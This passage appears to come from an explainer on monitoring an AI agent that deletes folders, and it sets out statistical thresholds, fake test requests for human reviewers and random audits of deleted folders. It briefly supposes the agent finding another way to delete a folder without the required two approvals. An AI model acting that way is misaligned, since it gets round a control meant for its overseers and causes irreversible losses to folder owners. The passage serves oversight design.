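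Other mistakes become visible only in use. Based on the full record, wrongful deletions should average at most 0.9 per 1,000 jobs. If that were correct, the chance of four or more in 1,000 jobs would be only about 1.3%, so four would be strong evidence that at least one assumption is false. The overseer could then check the assumptions one by one. If a folder disappeared without two approvals, either the agent found another way to delete it or somebody else did.

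The fake requests test the reviewers. If the reviewers still missed only 2.5% of them, they would miss four or more out of 40 less than 2% of the time. If tiredness had raised the miss rate to 10%, one month's test would detect the problem about 58% of the time, and two months' tests about 82% of the time.

Some wrongful deletions may go unnoticed until it's too late to reverse them. Somebody may look for a contract a year later, after the backup has expired, and until then the deletion won't count towards the limit of four. The company could reduce this risk by picking some deleted folders at random each month and asking their owners, while the backups still exist, whether they need anything from those folders.
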